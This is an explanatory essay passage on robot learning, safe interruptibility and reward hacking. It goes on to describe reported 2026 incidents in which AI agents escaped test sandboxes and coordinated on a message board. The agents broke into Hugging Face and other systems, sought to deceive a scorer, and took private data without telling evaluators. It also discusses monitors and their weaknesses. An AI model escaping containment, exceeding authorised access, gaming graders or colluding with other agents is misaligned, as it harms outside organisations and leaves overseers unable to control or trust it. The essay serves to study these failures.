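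A machine can also do the resetting. In *Robot Trains Robot* (2025), a robot arm holds up a humanoid that is learning to walk on a treadmill. If the humanoid tips too far or pulls too hard, the treadmill stops and the arm lifts it back into position. The arm gradually lowers during training until it carries almost no weight, which reduces the risk that the humanoid learns to depend on the support.

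### Human corrections

Some researchers ask for more human involvement instead. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, had an operator watch a robot arm as it learned and take over with a 3D mouse whenever it got stuck or into trouble. The learner stored the operator's movements along with its own. After an hour and a half of training with this system, HIL-SERL, the robot inserted a memory card into a motherboard every time. A robot that only imitated a similar amount of human data succeeded 29% of the time. Most of the other tasks took between one and two and a half hours of training, and the operator stepped in less often as the robot improved.

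The corrections are not always good. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot and tended to step in when it stopped making progress. Only 51.8% to 69.9% of their corrections were better than the action the robot had proposed.

Human interventions also take a lot of work, so *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to recognise unproductive exploration and steer the robot out of it. The paper reports 57% fewer human interventions and a success rate 8.6% higher than with earlier methods. But an operator who is there to correct a robot's grasp can also stop it from hitting somebody, so if automation lets the operator leave, something else has to prevent those collisions.

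### The warehouse robot

An intervention can also teach a robot something that nobody meant to teach. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, imagine a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or fetch boxes from outside for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, someone shuts the robot down and carries it in, so it earns 0. Outdoor work then averages

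½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

and the robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner considers the outdoor work more important.

One way to correct this is to leave interrupted trips out of the learning. The remaining trips all earned 1, so the robot values outdoor work at 1 and goes out. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing data can also introduce a bias. Suppose the operator doesn't care about rain and steps in only when the robot is about to drop its box. Without help, half the trips would fail, so outdoor work would be worth 0.5. Removing the interrupted trips still gives a value of 1, so the robot keeps going out and dropping boxes. The recorded rewards are the same in both cases, and only the reason for the interruptions differs.

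Orseau and Armstrong keep the data and represent an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour. Outdoors, the robot can either carry the box, which is worth 1, or shut down, which is worth 0. An interruption forces it to shut down.

### Q-learning and Sarsa

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After every step they move the estimate towards a target. When the robot has received a reward r and arrived in state s′, the targets are:

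- Q-learning: r + γ × the highest Q(s′, a′) of any action a′
- Sarsa: r + γ × Q(s′, a′) for the action a′ that the robot actually takes next

With γ set to 1 for simplicity, the value of going outside equals the value of the next action, because going out earns nothing by itself. Q-learning uses the best action outdoors, which is worth 1 whether or not someone then shuts the robot down. Sarsa uses 1 when the robot carries the box and 0 when it has to shut down, so its estimate settles at 0.5, below the 0.6 for indoor work.

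Sarsa needs only a small change. The modified version uses an action drawn from the robot's own policy, as if nobody had interrupted, instead of the action the robot took. If that policy carries the box 95% of the time and shuts down 5% of the time as exploration, going outside is worth 0.95. The value approaches 1 as exploration decreases.

Both methods depend on an accurate record of what the robot did. Suppose someone picks the robot up while its log still shows "carry the box". The recorded reward for carrying a box is then 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so even Q-learning estimates its value as 0.5.

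### What the proof assumes

Orseau and Armstrong prove that, under certain conditions, the effect of interruptions on Q-learning and the modified Sarsa disappears in the long run. The environment must have finitely many states and be ergodic, meaning the robot can always get back from wherever it goes. The robot must also try every action in every state infinitely often. The proof doesn't establish how strong the effect still is after two hours of training.

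Endless exploration conflicts with a reliable stop. If an interruption always happened at the same point, the robot would never find out what lies beyond it. The proof therefore lets the robot ignore some interruptions, but fewer over time. Under one schedule that meets the proof's conditions, the share it ignores after t steps can be 1/log t. After a million steps, about three and a half days at the Khepera's pace, that is still one press of the stop button in 14. An emergency stop has to work every time, so the proof doesn't cover one that always triggers at the same point. This does little harm at the edge of a staircase, because the robot doesn't need to learn the value of falling down it.

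Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that adjust a policy directly, without estimating values, can be made indifferent in the same way. They also assume the reward is correct.

Indifference also has a drawback, because the indifferent warehouse robot goes out in all weather and earns 0.5 per trip on average, less than if it had stayed indoors. If it had a rain sensor and learned from its interruptions in the ordinary way, it would go out on dry days, stay in on wet ones, and average 0.8. That is better when rain causes the interruptions. But if they came from a supervisor who was present half the time, the same learner could learn that outdoor work earns more when the supervisor is away. Whether a robot should learn from interruptions therefore depends on whether their cause is part of its job.

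### When being rescued pays

A robot can also learn to value interruptions too highly, which Orseau and Armstrong wanted to prevent as well. This is the more likely problem when people help a robot finish its task. Luo and colleagues advise operators to avoid repeated long interventions that end in success, because the robot then overestimates how well it is doing.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* how rescuing a robot can reinforce its mistakes. When a person rescues the robot and the trial ends in success, the reward spreads back over all the earlier steps, including the mistake. For example, suppose a careful grasp succeeds 70% of the time, and a hasty one would succeed 20% of the time without help. If an operator rescues every hasty grasp that goes wrong, the hasty grasp appears to succeed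 100% of the time, and the learner prefers it.

In theory, Q-learning should prevent this because it can learn from actions it didn't choose, and the learner could try the hasty grasp without help often enough to learn the grasp's true value. HIL-SERL can also learn from actions it didn't choose, but in a couple of hours of training it may see few unaided attempts from the positions where people usually step in.

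Liu and colleagues changed the training so that the steps leading up to a rescue received less credit. On five tasks with a real arm, the average success rate rose from 58.0% with HIL-SERL to 82.5%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 47.1% to 32.3%. They also trained the robot to copy the operator's corrections, so these figures don't show how much of the gain came from reducing the credit. The figures also don't show that any robot had been provoking rescues.

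*Res-HIL* (2026) moves further from indifference by using the timing of interventions to shape the reward. That makes sense if people step in because the robot has done something wrong, but if they do so because visitors have arrived, the robot learns from an event unrelated to its behaviour.

Resets can reward a robot in the same way. At Magna, a robot's score was its energy level, so a robot that staff carried off and recharged would have come back with a higher score than it had earned. If that happened regularly after exits, selection would have favoured robots that got out. Nobody reported such a pattern there or for Promobot's claimed second exit. A team that suspects this pattern can record the score when someone picks the robot up and exclude any gain from the rescue.

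## Unauthorised actions by learning software agents

Orseau and Armstrong's warehouse robot was imaginary. Also in 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues used an imaginary cleaning robot to explain how machine-learning systems of any kind could cause accidents. Ten years later, AI companies reported real accidents in which software agents acted outside their test or training environments and reached other organisations' computers. Some of the older robot cases help to explain these agents more than others do.

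### How robots became standard examples

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) distinguishes reward hacking from unsafe exploration, two problems that are easy to confuse after an accident. In reward hacking, an agent finds an unintended solution. A robot rewarded for seeing no mess could stop itself from seeing, perhaps by knocking a towel on top of itself, an example as retold in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). Unsafe exploration can do damage even when the reward is right. A robot trying out faster ways to mop might push the mop into an electrical outlet, which could destroy the robot in a single trial. The 2016 paper also cites a real machine, the evolved circuit that worked as a radio.

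A later paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), uses the example of a cleaning robot to define when a simplified reward is hackable. Suppose a clean attic is worth 1 to the owner, a clean bedroom 1.5 and a clean kitchen 3, but the designer gives the robot one point per room. If the robot has time for either the kitchen or the other two rooms, it will choose the other two, which earn 2 points instead of 1 but are worth 2.5 to the owner instead of 3. The simplified reward is hackable because it ranks two options in the opposite order to the true reward. If the bedroom were worth 2, the options would be worth the same to the owner and the one-point rule would be safe in this house.

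Since 2018, Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has kept a public list of real cases of what she calls specification gaming. The list includes the program that deleted its test's answer files and the video-game robots that walked up walls. One of the few physical robots on the list is a vacuum cleaner whose owner trained it to go fast without triggering its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back. Like Lehman and colleagues' collection, the list can't show how common such behaviour is.

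### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

An agent here is an AI model that works on a task over many steps by running programs and reading the results. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. In July 2026 some agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The same day METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research.

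The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a given program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called the flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The sandboxes had no direct internet connection, and the agents were supposed to work separately. But the agents could all install software from a shared internal service that was connected to the internet.

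According to OpenAI's technical report, the trouble had begun during training in May, when an agent got a spreadsheet task that unintentionally depended on online files it couldn't open. The agent tried to reach the internet through the shared service and failed. Four days later another agent left a note in the service asking for a missing file, and by 26 May some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed around then. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, but the on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI repaired the service only after the agents' heavy use made it fail on 4 July. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to exchange messages and reach the internet.

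Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories and some internal data. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name. The alert that finally led OpenAI to the intrusion came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made it public.

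OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. METR found that about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public.

### What the investigators concluded about motive

The evidence about motive comes from the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes while deciding what to do next. Many agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that nobody could break into 30 to 40% of its programs through the specified weakness. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to produce the correct flag without solving the task. But they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent obtained its flag, so hundreds of them looked for ways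 to deceive it.

METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed an interest in the scorer and 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts. An AI model produced these counts, which METR had no time to check carefully. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions. METR and OpenAI agree that the attack gained the agents nothing, because OpenAI's version of the test never checked how they had obtained the flag.

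Hugging Face took a milder view. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's post-mortem, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do.

There is some evidence that earlier unauthorised actions had raised the scores of OpenAI's agents, but none that earlier exits had done so for the robots that left their enclosures. OpenAI searched the records of a training run that contributed to the internal model and found that attempts to find hidden files, inspect network settings and probe the limits of tools became more frequent, and that training reinforced them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, suggested a similar mechanism in September, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. If the scoring program fails to detect cheating, it still gives the reward, which makes cheating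 more likely next time. The rising rate in one run suggests that rewards caused the increase, but to establish this, OpenAI would need to train a comparable model without those rewards.

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates under review and excluded the earlier training and the effectiveness of the safeguards. The team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, although that model had taken part in the attack. METR didn't notice the model lying but couldn't rule it out. Despite these limits, investigators could work from the agents' own records. Nobody has published such records for Gaak or Promobot.

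### Other companies and the September pause

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also acknowledged that their models got into real computer systems without authorisation during research or security tests, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. OpenAI's agents had worked around restrictions, but the other three companies traced their cases to misconfigured tests that had a live internet connection, similar to the gate that Promobot's engineer reportedly left open. But once connected, Meta's model also exploited a weakness in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems.

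In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company paused training of its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause ended on 1 October, so it would have begun around 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) instead dates the decision to 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions on US government websites over the summer.

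OpenAI's review of its agents' past activity has since found many more cases. By early October it had notified more than 100 organisations, though it still considered the Hugging Face incident the most severe, according to IANS's *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (2026). The Wikimedia Foundation found that agents had made unauthorised test edits to Wikipedia articles, which readers never saw. The agents' millions of queries may also have led to an outage in May, according to Infostart's *A Wikipédiát is megfúrták az OpenAI elszabadult ügynökei, belepiszkáltak ebbe-abba* (2026). In a June case, a model whose task involved only public information got into an organisation's internal system, downloaded 147,451 rows of non-public data and did not tell its evaluators. Financiarul reports that OpenAI published four June cases in October, and had discovered three of them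 only in August or September.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes, and it resumed training its most advanced models without internet access. It also requires automated monitoring of the chain of thought whenever models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above use tools in training or tests. No such monitor ran during the July tests. OpenAI says its current monitor would have raised an alert more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

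After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The default is therefore to stop, as it is in a robot whose motors need a continuous signal to run. But at July's average rate, the agents would have exchanged almost 300 messages and files in 30 minutes. OpenAI is also training its models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of trying riskier alternatives.

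Before it resumed training, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the new environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them leave their sandboxes and reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these. On 22 October, METR and Redwood reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

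### The cases point by point

| | Gaak and Promobot IR77 | OpenAI's agents in July |
|---|---|---|
| What was the boundary? | A makeshift paddock; a gate | Network restrictions, with one shared service as an exception |
| Was anyone watching? | Not when the robots left, by their owners' accounts | Staff had seen earlier warnings, but no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning |
| Did leaving serve the task? | No known benefit | The agents expected a benefit, but their scores did not improve |
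| Could the machine represent the boundary? | No sign that either could | Yes, many agents described it in words |
| How far did the effects spread? | A car park entrance; a traffic lane | Hugging Face, other outside services and OpenAI's own systems |

The remedy depends most on whether the machine can represent the boundary. Floreano and Mondada's Khepera robot had no information about where its corridor ended, so it could not have followed an instruction to stay inside. OpenAI's agents could read their instructions and compare an action with them. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then continued because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part.

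A chain of thought is not a complete record of what caused an action, but these texts show that the information was available. It rarely changed what the agents did. A few withdrew, but of those that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

In a later test, OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software from its public products could make agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. A robot like the Khepera would need a physical barrier or a new sensor instead.

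### One problem or two

OpenAI's summary supports the view that the older cases were early instances of one problem. In it, OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident reward hacking and compares it with a boat-racing game from about ten years earlier, in which an agent kept hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. On this view, a learner pursues its score even where the score differs from the designer's intention, and more capable learners find more of these differences. The Chalmers robot that stood on its wing tips fits this description, as do the simulated hiders that ran away with a box. Containment also failed in familiar ways. Every sandbox depended on the same shared service, and people who saw the early warnings did not stop the test.

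The opposing view is that a robot wandering through a gap has little in common with an agent pursuing a goal through a network. If somebody closes the only gap in a sturdy pen, a robot that bounces off the walls stays inside. By contrast, OpenAI repaired its service by 6 July, and agents had found another way out by 8 July. In a July post about a new model, OpenAI wrote that earlier models would stop when they hit a sandbox limit, while this one often kept trying.

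Communication between machines widens the difference. Suppose each of 1,200 machines has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they work separately, an average of 1.2 get out. If the first to find a way out can tell the others, there is a 70% chance that all of them can leave, for an average of about 840. An evolutionary program can also spread the controller of a robot that got out through a population, but only in the next generation and if leaving raised the robot's score.

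The second view is more convincing for Gaak and Promobot, since nothing links either robot's exit to a reward. The closer precedents for OpenAI's agents are machines that earned rewards in unintended ways, and most of those machines never left an enclosure.

But the agents were less purposeful than "pursuing a goal" suggests. METR found that they often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and tagged 44 of the 100 agents with opportunistic exploration. Like an exploring robot, they tried places without knowing what would result, but they could choose where to look using what they had read and what other agents told them.
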